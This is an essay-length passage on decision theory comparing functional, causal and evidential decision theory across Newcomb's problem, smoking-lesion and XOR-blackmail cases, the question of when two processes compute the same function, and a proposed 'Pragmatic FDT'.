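| A machine with a copy of her function | No | Yes | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

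Replacing the switch with a clerk, or the psychologist with a machine, changes the answer in the second column but not the advice. Replacing the clerk with the psychologist changes both the answer in the third column and the advice. MacAskill compared S acting directly with an observer he took to be a predictor in the full sense, so he moved from the top row of the table to the psychologist's row. That move changes both columns, and he attributed the change in advice to the second column instead of the third.

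These figures are for a decider who knows what fills the box. Often she wouldn't know, and then MacAskill's guess about FDT's advice could easily be right. Suppose she knows that a person looked at S but isn't sure whether he also thought about how she would reason. By the same averaging that applied to uncertain graphs, one-boxing is better with these payoffs if she thinks the chance that he modelled her is more than 1 in 980. People often think about how other people reason, and switches never do, so learning that a person was involved could well push her estimate over that threshold. She would then one-box only because the person's presence is evidence of dependence. If she learned that he had only checked for S, she would go back to taking both boxes, and if she learned that a switch was really a computer running her decision function, she would take one.

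### Whether dependence deserves this weight

MacAskill can restate his objection without mentioning agents. In all four cases the payoffs and the record are the same, and nothing the decider does now can change what is in the box, so CDT recommends two-boxing in all four. The standard form of EDT recommends one-boxing in all four, because if the decider takes the record as a guide to her own case, one-boxing is evidence that the money is in the box. Only FDT treats the clerk's case differently from the psychologist's, so its defenders have to explain why the presence of the decider's decision function should matter so much.

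Yudkowsky and Soares can appeal to their comparison with a sound calculator that gets its sum wrong. It is odd in the same way to imagine the decider's function and a sound copy of it giving different outputs. But there is nothing odd about imagining that a woman with S takes both boxes and still gets the clerk's money.

A causal decision theorist might not care what makes sense to imagine, but she should accept a test based on Yudkowsky's thought experiment about binding commitments, which also applies to these four cases. In this test, a follower of CDT can bind herself to one-boxing before the box is filled. If the clerk is going to test her for S, the commitment leaves her chance of a full box at 50% and costs her $1,000, so she turns it down. If the psychologist is going to model her, the commitment raises her chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, and she should be willing to pay up to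 $979,000 for it. She would refuse when S acts directly and accept when the machine runs her function, provided that the copy is made after she commits. Her answers match the third column of the table, and she reaches them by causal reasoning alone. FDT's distinction between the cases is therefore not arbitrary, since CDT, its main rival, supports the same distinction when she can commit early enough.

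A causal decision theorist can grant all this and still take both boxes once the psychologist has gone. Schwarz would do so even if the boxes were transparent. He accepts that nearly everyone who takes one box in that version gets $1 million, and that most people who take both get $1,000, but he still thinks two-boxing is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more.

MacAskill also has an argument aimed at people who already favour one-boxing. He says the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor simulated the decider or used some other method. Many people are drawn to one-boxing because one-boxers get rich, and in all four cases 99% of past one-boxers got rich. If that is a reason to take one box from the psychologist, it seems an equally good reason to take one box from the clerk.

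A defender of FDT can answer that the clerk's one-boxers did not get rich by one-boxing. Among players with S, those who took one box got $1,000,000 and those who took both got $1,001,000. Among players without S, one-boxers got nothing and two-boxers got $1,000. Two-boxers did better in each group, and one-boxers did better overall only because more of them had S. A causal decision theorist will say that the same is true of the psychologist's players if we group them by whether the box was full. But S was there before anyone's decision function played any role, whereas the psychologist's boxes were full or empty because of her predictions of the players' decisions, so grouping her players by what was in the box largely sorts them by their own decisions.

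This answer fits a distinction Abram Demski proposed in a comment on MacAskill's critique. Some Newcomb problems are "evidential", because the choice is evidence about the money, and some are "functional", because the money depends on the decider's function. He suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares would not want to one-box in a problem that is only evidential. The clerk's game is only evidential, while the psychologist's is both. Anyone who accepts FDT on these grounds can no longer argue for one-boxing from the record alone, and has to show that the box was full *because of* how one-boxers decide.

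The argument has now moved on from whether an agent makes the prediction. omnizoid thinks FDT is often a fine account of what type of agent one would want to be, but a terrible account of what is wise to do in a particular situation. Heighn denies that these are different questions, because the only way to do something is to have a decision procedure that does it. If Heighn is right, a woman who should have committed to one-boxing before the psychologist arrived should also one-box after the psychologist has left.

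## Why is a lesion, a gene or a nationality treated differently from a predictor?

The smoking lesion problem and Newcomb's problem have the same causal structure. In the first, a lesion causes smoking and, by a separate route, cancer. In the second, the state of the decider's brain when the predictor studies her causes her choice and, by a separate route, the prediction. Yet when a follower of FDT imagines acting differently, she lets the prediction vary and keeps the lesion fixed. If she may suppose that the predictor found her brain in a different state, why may she not also suppose that she was born without the lesion?

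### Which way the dependence runs

The predictor examines the agent's brain to find out what choice her reasoning will lead to. So although the prediction comes before the choice, it depends on the output of her decision function, just as the choice does.

The lesion can affect what a woman wants, and so which function she runs, but neither the lesion nor the cancer depends on that function's output.

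Women who refrain from smoking are less likely to have the lesion than women who smoke, so a follower of EDT who imagines a woman refraining infers that she probably never had it. CDT and FDT both forbid this backward reasoning from a choice to its causes. An engineer who asks what would happen if a valve were open works out where the water would go, and doesn't revise her opinion about who had been in the room. FDT likewise supposes a different output of the function and works out what would follow from it, without revising what came before.

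A causal decision theorist therefore agrees with FDT about the lesion, since both theories hold it fixed. She has to object that FDT intervenes too early, at a point where the intervention also changes the prediction.

### When the lesion changes how she decides

So far the lesion has affected what the woman wants. A harder test is a lesion that changes how she decides, for instance by making people abandon FDT for a cruder rule. That lesion helps determine whether she follows FDT, so it may seem that her reasoning and her cancer can no longer vary independently.

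FDT can recommend smoking even if the lesion affects whether someone follows FDT, because the influence still runs from the lesion to the reasoning. Suppose that half of all women have the lesion, and that 10% of those with it follow FDT, compared with 90% of those without it. A woman who learns that she follows FDT then has a 10% chance of having the lesion, down from 50%, and her chance of cancer is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.8%. That chance is the same whichever way FDT tells her to choose. Her expected value is $893,000 if she smokes and $892,000 if she refrains, so she smokes.

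But the woman is probably no longer facing the smoking lesion problem. That problem counted against EDT because smoking was evidence of the lesion. If she knows that she follows FDT, and knows what she wants and what FDT advises, she can foresee that she will smoke, so smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares preserve the original problem in their formal model only by assuming that the woman doesn't know her own preferences, an assumption that Eells had already criticised as contrived.

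In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice stays linked to the prediction even if she is certain that she follows FDT and will one-box. The money will still be there because the predictor worked out what FDT would tell her to do. The lesion's correlation with smoking would vanish among people who all decided alike, but a good predictor would still be right about every one of them.

### What a commitment can change

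Yudkowsky's thought experiment about binding commitments gives some independent support for this ordering. A follower of CDT would pay before the prediction to be bound to one-box, but would not pay to be bound to refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2004 paper by Burgess for the same point.

The test gives the same results if the decider makes both commitments years earlier, before any lesion has formed. Her commitment to one-box still changes what the predictor will find when he studies her, but her commitment not to smoke still achieves nothing, because lesions do not form in response to promises. The test therefore reflects more than the fact that she can commit before the prediction is made, whereas the lesion is already there when she thinks of making a promise. Committing early helps only if what she wants to influence responds to how she is going to decide.

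Burgess did not conclude that anyone should one-box without a prior commitment to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares count him among the causal decision theorists who think it is rational to want to be bound to one-boxing in advance and then, if not bound, to take both boxes, even though this is inconsistent over time.

### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theorists have their own argument that choosing to smoke is no further evidence of cancer, Eells's tickle defence. Schwarz sets it out in his blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, and Arif Ahmed endorses it in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A lesion or gene that makes people smoke presumably does so by giving them a strong urge, and a person can usually tell whether she has one. Once she has noticed the urge, she already has evidence that she is at risk of cancer, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it.

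Suppose that feeling the urge makes it 80% likely that a woman has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 79.4% whether she smokes or refrains. Smoking is worth $207,000 and refraining $206,000, so a follower of EDT smokes. In the standard calculation, refraining was worth $794,000 only because it lowered the probability of a lesion to 20%. Once a woman has felt the urge, refraining gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

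The defence makes two assumptions, and Schwarz thinks both can be questioned. One is that the gene works through desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that also affects whether people who intend to smoke do so. Ahmed replies that such a person is choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply.

Schwarz is more worried by the assumption that a rational person knows her own desires. According to decision theory, she should choose what is best given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could do that reliably without being able to report what they are. Ahmed suggests that she would learn her desires while deliberating, as she became confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz answers that if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news. By the time she is certain, she has made up her mind, and EDT can no longer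 assign a value to refraining because it can't condition on an act with zero probability.

Schwarz then gives a lesion case designed to avoid the defence. A gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so overwhelming that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a mild desire. The decider lacks the gene and only slightly prefers smoking, but she can't tell this by introspection. If she refrains, she can be almost sure that she doesn't have the gene, since carriers always smoke. So EDT recommends refraining, while CDT recommends smoking. FDT should also recommend smoking, because her genes do not depend on what her decision function returns. Schwarz is not completely convinced that the case is coherent, but he can't see what is wrong with it.

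If the tickle defence works, it tends to work in Newcomb's problem too. Suppose the decider notices a strong inclination to one-box, and this inclination was the predictor's only evidence. The opaque box is then 99% likely to be full whichever act she chooses. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so a follower of EDT takes both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, by Huttegger, describes the "tickle" or "metatickle" defence as an attempt by Eells and Richard Jeffrey to bring causal concerns into EDT through deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the resulting version of EDT smokes and two-boxes. It avoids the bad advice about smoking but gives up the million that had made EDT attractive.

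An evidentialist might hope to apply the defence to lesion cases but not to predictors. People notice cravings, but a person can seldom notice everything about herself that a 99% accurate predictor has found out. Her choice would then still be evidence about what is in the box, so she could one-box and smoke, as FDT advises, without appealing to functions.

Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two theories again with XOR blackmail, a problem by Soares and Fallenstein. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees whether she would pay him $1,000 on reading a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

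A follower of EDT pays because, given that the letter has come, the house is sound if she pays and has termites if she refuses. Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't change her decision, because the link between paying and termites doesn't pass through any urge she might have noticed. A follower of FDT sees that her function's output determines *when* she receives the letter. If she is someone who pays, it comes only when the house is sound, and if she is someone who refuses, it comes only when the house has termites. The letter therefore depends on her function, as a prediction does, but the presence of termites doesn't, just as a lesion doesn't. With a 10% chance of termites, the policy of paying costs her $100,900 on average and the policy of refusing costs $100,000, so she refuses. A follower of CDT also refuses, for the simpler reason that paying won't get rid of termites.

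### Genetic Newcomb problems

Replacing the lesion with a gene, and the cancer with money, makes many people less sure of their verdict. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Johannes Treutlein (2017) calls cases "medical Newcomb problems" when a physical cause that is not itself a decision process affects both the choice and the outcome. Yudkowsky's example was a gene that causes throat abscesses and inclines people to chew gum. He held that one should chew, and Treutlein reports that most people who discussed such cases on LessWrong agreed.

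Caspar Oesterheld's "Two-Boxing Gene" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which a certain gene is correlated with taking both boxes. Omega, LessWrong writers' name for a near-infallible predictor, examines the decider's DNA and fills the opaque box if the gene is missing, without simulating anyone. Oesterheld expected most LessWrong readers to one-box here, and he asked how the case differed from the smoking lesion, since Omega does little more than pay out money according to people's genes. A reader who one-boxes in his problem but smokes in the smoking lesion seems to be relying on Omega's presence to distinguish the two.

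This case has the same structure as that of an agent who reads process S, and a follower of FDT should take both boxes if the gene is all that matters. But Wei Dai, who devised a relative of FDT called updateless decision theory (UDT), noticed that Oesterheld had not said how Omega knew which gene to look at. As Treutlein reports the argument, Omega might have done a study to find out which genes correlate with which ways of deciding. If followers of UDT one-box, Omega will find that the genes they carry correlate with one-boxing. Their genes don't depend on their decision, but Omega's interpretation of those genes does. Dai contrasted this with a version where Omega tests for a randomly picked gene that happens to correlate with two-boxing. In that version, the same boxes are full whatever followers of UDT do, so they may as well take both and get the extra $1,000.

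Treutlein wanted a case without this loophole. In his Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega tells the decider that it tossed a coin when it created her. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made her so that she would one-box in this problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the box empty and made her so that she would two-box. Omega may have given her a particular decision theory or added one fixed rule to an ordinary human brain. EDT recommends one-boxing, because that would be conclusive evidence that the coin landed heads. Treutlein thinks this is the winning choice. He also thinks that CDT and timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, would two-box, because a coin is not a decision algorithm and nobody's reasoning can determine how it landed.

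One commenter objected that the coin, not EDT, determines who gets the million. In the commenter's example, Omega creates six children, three on heads and three on tails. Three teachers each bring up one heads child and one tails child, and one teaches CDT, one EDT and one a theory like FDT. Whatever they were taught, the heads children one-box and get the million, and the tails children two-box and get $1,000. The tails child who learned EDT intends to take one box but somehow takes two. Treutlein replied that Omega could have arranged for the tails children never to find EDT convincing, and added half-jokingly that a reader he hadn't persuaded might be living in the tails world.

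His reply shows that much depends on how Omega influences the decider. If Omega overrides her reasoning, no decision theory can guide her, since her act will not follow from any. If Omega instead picks a way of reasoning because it leads to one-boxing here, then Omega must have worked out what that way of reasoning recommends. Whether Omega would install FDT on heads or on tails would then depend on what FDT recommends in this problem. A follower of FDT would therefore have a reason to one-box after all, because if FDT recommends one-boxing, the coin must have landed heads for her to be following it.

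Treutlein considers this line of thought on behalf of UDT and asks why it wouldn't also tell people to give up smoking. It need not, because nobody gives people a lesion because of what they will later decide. A lesion gives a woman a taste for cigarettes, and she would have had the same lesion even if that taste had led her to a different decision. Still, Treutlein reads UDT as two-boxing, but one commenter thought a selfish follower of UDT would one-box, because one-boxing provably implies finding the money. If people who know these theories well disagree about what they recommend, the description of the problem probably doesn't specify the dependence.

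In a second version of the problem, Omega still tosses the coin and creates the decider accordingly, but it then simulates her and fills the box according to the result. Treutlein expects UDT to one-box here, and he finds it confusing that the best choice should change when the correlation between act and money has not. MacAskill made a similar complaint about the observer and process S, and a defender of FDT can give the same answer, that the money depends on the decider's function in the second version and perhaps not in the first. Treutlein concludes instead that a decider who can get evidence about her situation by acting should use it in both versions. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* grants that plain EDT loses in various problems and proposes a compromise that adds evidential reasoning to timeless or updateless decision theory.

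### Predictors who know very little

If genes can support a prediction that doesn't depend on the decider's function, so can many other things. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill separately objects that FDT fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. He gives three ways to predict someone's choice without running her algorithm. The predictor might know where she comes from, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. He might know how she has acted before. Or he might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave it behind. His predictions need only be noticeably better than chance, since the opaque box might hold a million. FDT would treat most such links as mere correlations and take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt the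 theory.

MacAskill argues that counting similar algorithms as well as identical ones would not help, because a predictor who knows only that someone is Scottish has nothing similar to her algorithm. Defenders could claim that the predictor's guess still depends subjunctively on her choice. But MacAskill objects that without an account of such dependence, nobody can check the claim, and FDT becomes "a promissory note" instead of a theory.

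His three predictors are less alike than he suggests. Nationality works like eye colour in Levinstein and Soares's example. If a woman knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor fills the box for every Scot, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so even a follower of EDT would take both boxes. EDT and FDT would differ only if she didn't know her own nationality, which is rare, or didn't know the predictor's method. A gene is a better example, because people don't usually know which genes they have.

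If she doesn't know the predictor's method, FDT doesn't obviously recommend two-boxing. Suppose she knows only that he has been right 60% of the time, both about one-boxers and about two-boxers. If his guess depends on her function to that degree, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. If it doesn't depend on her function at all, two-boxing is better by $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected utility as long as she thinks the chance of dependence is above 1 in 200. MacAskill may well be right that most ways of predicting people involve no model of them, but it wouldn't follow that FDT recommends two-boxing in most of the Newcomb problems a person might actually meet.

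*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes another kind of case, based on past conduct, that someone could almost run as an experiment. A person swallows a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. She then sees a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque one containing $1,000 or nothing. Any money she takes goes to her favourite charity. The experimenter tells her that she took the same pill and faced the same choice yesterday, and that he has put the $1,000 in the opaque box only if she took that box alone yesterday.

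This experimenter has no theory about her mind and predicts today's choice from a record of yesterday's. But yesterday she had the same information and no memory of an earlier round, so if she reasons the same way today, the same function produces both choices, and his prediction copies its earlier output. Schwarz thinks that many people in her place could be more than 80% confident that the story was true. At 80%, and assuming that she reasons the same way on both days, one-boxing is better under FDT by 0.8 × $1,000 − $10 = $790. So MacAskill is right that a predictor who goes by past conduct isn't running her algorithm, but the prediction can still depend on it. The link would be much weaker if the predictor relied on conduct from long ago, when she thought differently.

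The green paint works more like a lesion, except that the predictor applied it himself. If he only assumes that people grab things in their favourite colour, he would have left the opaque box empty even if her function had returned "one box", and she should take both boxes. But if he considered whether *she* would resist the temptation after thinking about the money, he has begun to model her.

The examples divide the same way when we ask what a commitment to one-box would change. Making one would not change whether a woman is Scottish or whether she likes green. But if she had made it before yesterday's round of Schwarz's experiment, it would have changed what the experimenter wrote down. A follower of CDT would pay to make that commitment, and would refuse the others unless the predictor was going to take the commitment itself into account.

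### Evidential and functional Newcomb problems

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski partly agreed with the charge. He shared the intuition that FDT takes two boxes more often than one would like, and said that simplified formal versions of it do fail in problems where the decider can simulate her predictor. He saw this as an extra requirement on a future account of what would follow if a function had a different output, not as a reason to abandon the theory. He thought researchers could start with strong predictors, where one-boxing is fairly easy to get, and then look for an account that one-boxes more widely.

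He was less sure that one-boxing is right when the predictor uses methods as weak as MacAskill's, and he meant his distinction between "evidential" and "functional" Newcomb problems for these cases. When the boxes are transparent and the decider has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, but its presence still depends on her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares one-box in this case, so they already accept a problem that is functional without being evidential. The gene that Omega picks at random gives a problem that is evidential but not functional. On this view, FDT's two-boxing in such cases follows from the theory's main idea and is not an oversight.

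Demski then suggested that even nationality might not be purely evidential. If Scots choose differently from the English, there is presumably a reason. Suppose the decider is Scottish, 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and the tale helps explain why she two-boxes. When she imagines one-boxing, she should perhaps imagine that the other Scots who grew up with the tale one-box too. That would slightly change the predictor's statistics about Scots, though Demski allowed that a change of 10% might not alter the predictor's guess.

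Whether it is enough depends on how evenly other Scots are split. Suppose the predictor fills the box for Scots only if most Scots one-box. If 45% of Scots one-box regardless, 45% two-box regardless, and the remaining 10% are readers of the tale who reason as she does, then the readers' shared conclusion determines whether the box is filled. One-boxing gets her $1,000,000, and two-boxing gets her $1,000. If 60% one-box regardless, the box is full whatever the readers do, and she should take both. With these payoffs, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 that the readers are decisive would justify one-boxing. *Newcomb's Problem*, a book review, gives a similar everyday example, in which a voter who finds herself going to the polls gains evidence that other people like her are going too.

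But the tale is a common cause, as a lesion is. If it only made its readers fond of picking things up, they would be like smokers who share a craving, and supposing that one of them had decided differently would imply nothing about the others. Demski's suggestion works only if the tale taught them a way of thinking, so that when one reader works through the problem, the others are working through it too. People raised on the same story would still differ in many other ways, and his example doesn't settle how many of those differences their reasoning could contain before it stopped being the same reasoning.

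## When do two processes compute the same function?

FDT gives definite advice only if there is a fact about which systems compute the decider's function. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no such fact until someone chooses how to interpret the systems' symbols.

### The two calculators

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign country. The foreign one works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one would not, and vice versa. When someone enters 6288 + 1048, the ordinary one displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336.

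MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result, so the two machines compute different functions. But if people in that country put the sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the machines compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks the physical facts about the calculators are compatible with both interpretations. A predictor's simulation is also a physical process that somebody has to interpret, so he concludes that FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another, and that no fact settles which interpretation is correct.

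Yudkowsky and Soares take the dependence graph as given and don't explain when two processes compute the same function. Kocurek notes that defenders of functional decision theory say little about what a decision algorithm is. He treats it roughly as a rule that assigns each option an expected value in each situation. Two people who always make the same choices could then have different algorithms because they value the options differently, though a predictor who cared only about their choices could ignore that difference.

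The reversed sign is less of a difficulty in Newcomb's problem than MacAskill suggests. Imagine a machine that runs a copy of the decider's function but prints "both" when the copy one-boxes and "one box" when it two-boxes. An engineer has wired the safe to release the $1,000,000 when the machine prints "both", and a fault reverses the result 1% of the time. One-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, whether we say the machine computes her function in an odd code or computes a different function. If the engineer had wired the safe to open on "one box" instead, one-boxing would be worth $10,000 and two-boxing $991,000. Her best choice depends on the physical wiring, so she doesn't need to settle what the printed words mean.

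MacAskill's other worry is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a system performs a computation if some mapping takes its physical states to the computation's states. There are a great many mappings, so many systems will perform any given computation. Part of the US economy might happen to match the decider's function under one of them. If it did, then when she imagined her function returning "one box" instead of "both", she would also have to imagine a different economy, and that difference could easily matter more to her than anything in the boxes.

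### Rocks that compute

Philosophers of mind argued about such mappings long before FDT. In 1988, Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system exposed to its surroundings implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the proof using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

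Radiation from outside constantly disturbs the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Its states during the seven successive minutes can be labeled *s*1 to *s*7. An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, can then be mapped onto the rock if "A" stands for being in *s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7, and "B" stands for being in *s*2, *s*4 or *s*6. Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

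If Putnam is right, his argument applies to the decider's brain as well as to the economy. *Computation Implementation Cognition* points out that a single brain would implement infinitely many functional organisations at once. A follower of FDT is supposed to choose the output of her decision function, but she would have infinitely many such functions.

Chalmers replies that a computation requires more than a matching sequence of states. If the system were in the state labelled A, it would have to move to the state labelled B, however it had reached A. The rock fails this test because a slightly different disturbance at 12:03 could have sent it into a state with no label. An automaton's rule also covers states that the automaton doesn't enter on a particular run. If the rule takes C to D, something about the rock must make it go from C to D if it were in C, and Putnam's mapping doesn't provide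 this. The rock reproduces one *trace* of the automaton, the list of states from a single run, without having the automaton's structure.

Chalmers then found that his own condition was too easy to satisfy. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a series of states whatever happens outside, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. Each dial position can stand for a separate run of the automaton, with the clock marking the steps. With enough dial positions, every state of the automaton appears in some run and leads reliably to the right successor. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

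Chalmers's solution uses automata whose states have several components, as *Causal Topology* (2019) explains. A mapping must then match the system's parts and their effects on one another, which is much harder to contrive than a set of labels for the whole system. These automata have no more computing power than the simple kind, since each finite one has a simple counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. Chalmers wants the extra structure because he is asking which systems have minds. FDT may need less, because a predictor can correctly predict the decider's choice without having thoughts like hers.

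Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argues only that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This might be enough to raise a problem in a debate about minds, because it is hard to see how states that a system never enters could affect what it feels. It is much less of a problem for FDT, because a follower of FDT wants to know what would be different if her function returned something else, and a trace doesn't contain that information.

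Suppose a run of wheat prices matched an agent's train of thought under some elaborate code. That would give her no reason to consider wheat prices when deciding, because somebody could have found an equally good code if she had decided the other way. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that by Putnam's method the list 1, 2, 3 and so on would implement any program, with each number standing for a step, but that such a mapping only lists the steps. For the prices to count as a match, the code would have to be fixed before anyone knew her choice and keep working when she faced new problems.

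### Demski's reply

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski accepts that FDT needs facts about which computations are taking place. He is happy with this because he thinks he already needs such facts to say whether an organism is suffering. In his view, that depends on the computations it performs, whatever it is made of. Someone who denies that there are such facts can't hold this view, and Demski asks what they would say about consciousness instead.

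This should worry a critic who thinks the mind is a kind of computation, but not Putnam, who used the rock to argue against that theory. Demski also agrees with MacAskill that a satisfactory account must not imply that very many processes run very many algorithms at once, and he calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

Demski adds that the problem doesn't arise in some simplified models. In one, modal updateless decision theory, an agent works out its options from what it can prove about programs, including its own. The modeller has written everything down as a program, so no one has to interpret a physical object, such as a rock, as computing something. For messier cases, Demski suggests treating the relevant "what if" claims as partly subjective, as Bayesians already treat the probabilities in a decision problem. He grants that more indeterminacy is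 still worse than less.

### Functions, algorithms and lookup tables

Heighn answers the calculator example by distinguishing functions from algorithms. Quicksort and counting sort are different algorithms, but both put a list in order, so they compute the same function, and FDT is about functions. Heighn also denies that what a calculator computes can depend on how people read it, since different people can read it differently. The two calculators therefore compute different functions. But the foreign one has to calculate the ordinary sum before attaching the minus sign, so it uses our calculator's function as a component, and both machines depend on that function.

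A commenter asked why the order couldn't be reversed, with our calculator working out −7336 and then dropping the sign. Heighn replied that MacAskill's description suits the original order better, because if 2 + 2 were 5 tomorrow, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5. But that would also be true if the order were reversed. A manufacturer could also build the foreign calculator to reverse the sign of each number first and then add −6288 to −1048, so that it never computed the positive sum. The steps a machine goes through are part of its algorithm, and Heighn had just said that FDT is not about algorithms. It would be simpler to say that the outputs have a fixed relation, so anyone who knows one can work out the other.

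Even that is not enough, as a lookup table shows. Suppose an assistant has recorded the decider's choice in every situation she has faced, and a machine fills the opaque box according to the entry for her present situation. As in Schwarz's memory-pill case, she has forgotten the earlier occasion and reasons just as she did then. The machine does no reasoning, but the entry depends on her decision function, so she should take one box.

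Suppose somebody had filled in the table by tossing coins, and by luck every entry matched the assistant's. Both tables pair the same situations with the same choices, so by the letter of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, both compute the decider's function over those situations. But the coins would have landed the same way whatever her function returned, so with the coin-tossed table she should take both boxes. Examining the machine wouldn't help her, since the tables differ only in where their entries came from. Chalmers's condition doesn't distinguish them either, because each responds reliably to every situation it lists. An account of physical computation could therefore answer Putnam completely and still not settle whether a prediction depends on what her function returns, which a follower of FDT needs to know.

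The decider's function plays no part in explaining why the coin-toss table agrees with her. That explanation need not involve a shared history, since the alien calculator does without one. A table filled in by coin tosses would match her on ten two-way choices only about once in 1,024 attempts, so a long run of matches is good evidence that something other than luck is responsible.

### Casper's definition

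Stephen Casper thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's definition leaves out predictors who learn from behaviour. In *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, he imagines a predictor who watches how an agent acts, perhaps in other Newcomb problems, and guesses what kind of source code it runs. This predictor could do better than chance without knowing the agent's function. Casper therefore defines dependence by his source-code test, which counts only correlations that would survive a different choice of code.

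Heighn objects that the original definition already covers this case. Suppose the predictor expects one-boxing if and only if the decider one-boxed in more than half of 100 earlier rounds. The same decision procedure produced those choices and is producing her present one. She gets $1,000,000 if it always returns "one box" and $1,000 if it always returns "both". Heighn knows of no important problem that fits Casper's definition but not Yudkowsky and Soares's. Heighn also dislikes the word "predictor", since dependence needn't involve prediction.

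Casper accepted much of this and said he had criticised something closer to MacAskill's definition. But he defended his own definition as more practical for an agent that might change its strategy after 100 rounds. Heighn replied that if the code actually changes, full dependence disappears under either definition.

The example leaves out what the decider remembers. Her observations are an input to her function, so if she knows that this is the last round and that she one-boxed in all the others, the input is new to her. Returning "both" for this input needn't change what she returned for the earlier ones, so she can take $1,001,000. Heighn describes a similar way to exploit the predictor over many rounds, in which she one-boxes just over half the time to keep the opaque box full and gets an average of nearly $1,000,500 per round. A record of past choices gives her FDT's special reason to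 one-box only if she was solving the same problem then as now. Otherwise she has just the ordinary causal reason that today's choice will go on the record.

Casper's test depends on when the decider imagines getting new code. If she imagines getting it after the predictor has studied the old code, her choice changes and the prediction doesn't, even in the standard Newcomb's problem, so she must imagine the change happening before the predictor looks. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT in which the decider asks what would happen if she used a different function, and they rejected it for a related reason. To keep the predictions accurate, she would have to imagine every predictor of her actual function behaving as though that function gave the new one's outputs, which is the kind of supposition the variant was meant to avoid. A commenter on Casper's post objected that a follower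 of this kind of theory has a fixed algorithm and determines what it returns, rather than choosing the algorithm itself.

### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, which a decision theorist proposed on the Alignment Forum in 2026, has no general definition of when two processes compute the same function. An agent who follows it uses four steps to look for matches that she can find and use.

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her default.
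2. She searches for probable matches between her own decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each match, she finds the way of deciding that would be best if the matching process decided correspondingly. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT says.
4. If the best result beats the default, she acts on that match. If none does, she follows CDT.

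A match is a reversible relabelling of inputs and outputs. Let *f* be her function, *g* the other process's function and *r* the relabelling. The two match if, for every input *x* that the relabelling covers,

*g*(*r*(*x*)) = *r*(*f*(*x*))

In other words, relabelling the input and then running *g* gives the same result as running *f* and then relabelling the output. For MacAskill's calculators, *r* leaves the inputs alone and switches the sign of the outputs. For 6288 + 1048, both sides equal −7336, and we can check this without deciding what the minus sign means.

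The condition is very weak when the relabelling covers only one input. If the decider one-boxes on a day when the price of wheat rises, we can relabel "the two boxes" as "today's market" and "one box" as "rise", and the equation holds. So most of the work falls on the methods for checking a match, which are the ones that people already use:

- An exact copy or a faithful simulation hardly needs checking.
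- The same code on two computers should give the same results, apart from known problems such as hardware faults.
- Different code can do the same job, as when two chess engines always pick the same move.
- Two systems may match only on what matters, like negotiators from one culture who respond alike to a low offer.
- When the decider can't see inside a process, she can try many inputs and look for one on which it differs from her.
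- If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check the record and run randomised trials.

The last method can distinguish a predictor who reads a gene from one who models people. An experimenter could toss a coin to decide which volunteers to train as one-boxers and which as two-boxers, before the predictor sees any of them. The full boxes should go to the trained one-boxers if the predictor models how people decide, but the training should make no difference if it only reads their genes. This is close to Casper's test, but the experimenter runs it on other people, so nobody has to imagine choosing her own code.

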